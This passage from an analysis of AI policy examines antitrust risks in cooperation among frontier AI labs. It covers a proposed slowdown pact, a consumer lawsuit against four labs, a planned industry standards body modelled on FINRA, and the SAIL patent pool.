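Amodei and Lehane could both be right, because they were talking about different things. Labs can already warn each other about a new way to trick their models, but a pact not to train a larger model before next summer would be much closer to an agreement to limit output.

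Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* draws the same distinction. It cites a 2014 statement in which the Justice Department and the FTC reassured companies that they could share technical information about cyberattacks. That statement is a good template for sharing information about faults in AI models, but it dealt with threat signatures and defences and offers little guidance on agreements about release dates or the pace of research.

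Enforcers responded coolly to the idea of a waiver. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that the big labs would use the rules to keep smaller rivals out. Lina Khan and Jonathan Kanter, two former officials who rarely agree with him, also thought existing law was enough. Stanley Woodward, head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, invited the labs to bring him their concerns. Hanley and Rao (2026) go further than any of them in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, calling the request a ruse. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, AI companies had approached both Congress and regulators about a broad exemption, whereas Amodei described a narrow waiver.

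Four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on 18 September. Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the complaint relies on executives' public statements and press reports, with no leaked documents or secret witnesses. The plaintiffs claim that the companies' agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public", and they cite Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew the risk. They want triple damages and an order to stop the alleged agreement.

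Public statements of sympathy for a slowdown don't prove that anyone agreed to one, so the plaintiffs may struggle to prove their case. But the case shows why a friendly Justice Department isn't enough to reassure a company's lawyers. The agencies explain in official guidance when they intend to sue, and courts may find that guidance persuasive, but customers can still sue.

In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a panel of experts about an antitrust exemption. Most opposed one, and many wanted guidance, for example through business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells a company whether it would challenge a specific plan. One expert noted that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

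Another expert mentioned a 1978 Supreme Court case that could be a serious obstacle to a joint slowdown. The National Society of Professional Engineers had forbidden its members to bid against each other on price, and argued that cheap bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court refused to consider the argument, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Labs that agreed to slow down because racing is dangerous would be making much the same argument. Labs that built a shared base would have a stronger defence, since they could say they had created a better product together. If all the leading labs joined, however, the consortium's schedule would largely determine how fast the industry moved, and plaintiffs might call that a slowdown too.

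A government can avoid much of this difficulty by setting binding limits itself, so that rival companies don't have to agree on them. The White House's AI accord is a much weaker version of this because it is voluntary. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed at a meeting on 3 December to hire external auditors by the end of the month. Each company will monitor its own models.

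### A standards body and a patent pool

The standards body that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are planning would have them work more closely together without sharing model weights. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) traces the idea to Demis Hassabis, who in July called for an American organisation to test the most powerful models before release. He expected industry to provide most of the money, because good testers and large-scale tests are expensive.

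According to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026), the labs would model the proposed authority on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers. But a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises FINRA and must approve most of its rules. The labs plan to start without government oversight, according to The Information. No public official would then be there to confirm that a rule that delays a competitor's model is really about safety.

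Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, has accused the big American labs of forming a "cartel". He accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to letting the largest companies write them. Cohere competes with those labs, but his concern is reasonable. If OpenAI helps to decide how a model must perform on a dangerous-skills test, it also helps to decide when Cohere can sell its next model. The body could reduce this problem by giving smaller developers seats, publishing its criteria and hiring testers who don't work for any lab. It would also have to prevent the companies that pay the most from controlling the tests, as would a consortium that allocates votes by contribution.

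Patents are easier to share. In April 2026 Anthropic, Genentech, IBM, Meta and Microsoft founded the Shared AI License Foundation (SAIL), whose members license their patents on foundation models (large general-purpose models) to one another. eBay and TD Bank Group are observers on its board, and Block and Figma have joined as members. The licences are non-exclusive, so a company can still license the same invention to others. The Shared AI License Foundation (2026) says its members have acquired or filed more than 33,000 patent families since 2019, but they share only those that cover foundation models.

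SAIL lets a member use another member's patented training method without fear of a lawsuit. It doesn't require the other company to explain how to make the method work, hand over its data or reveal the experiments behind it, and those are usually what a lab most wants to keep secret. This makes the pool fairly easy to join, but it also limits the savings, because Birch would still need someone to train a base model even if it had a licence from every member.
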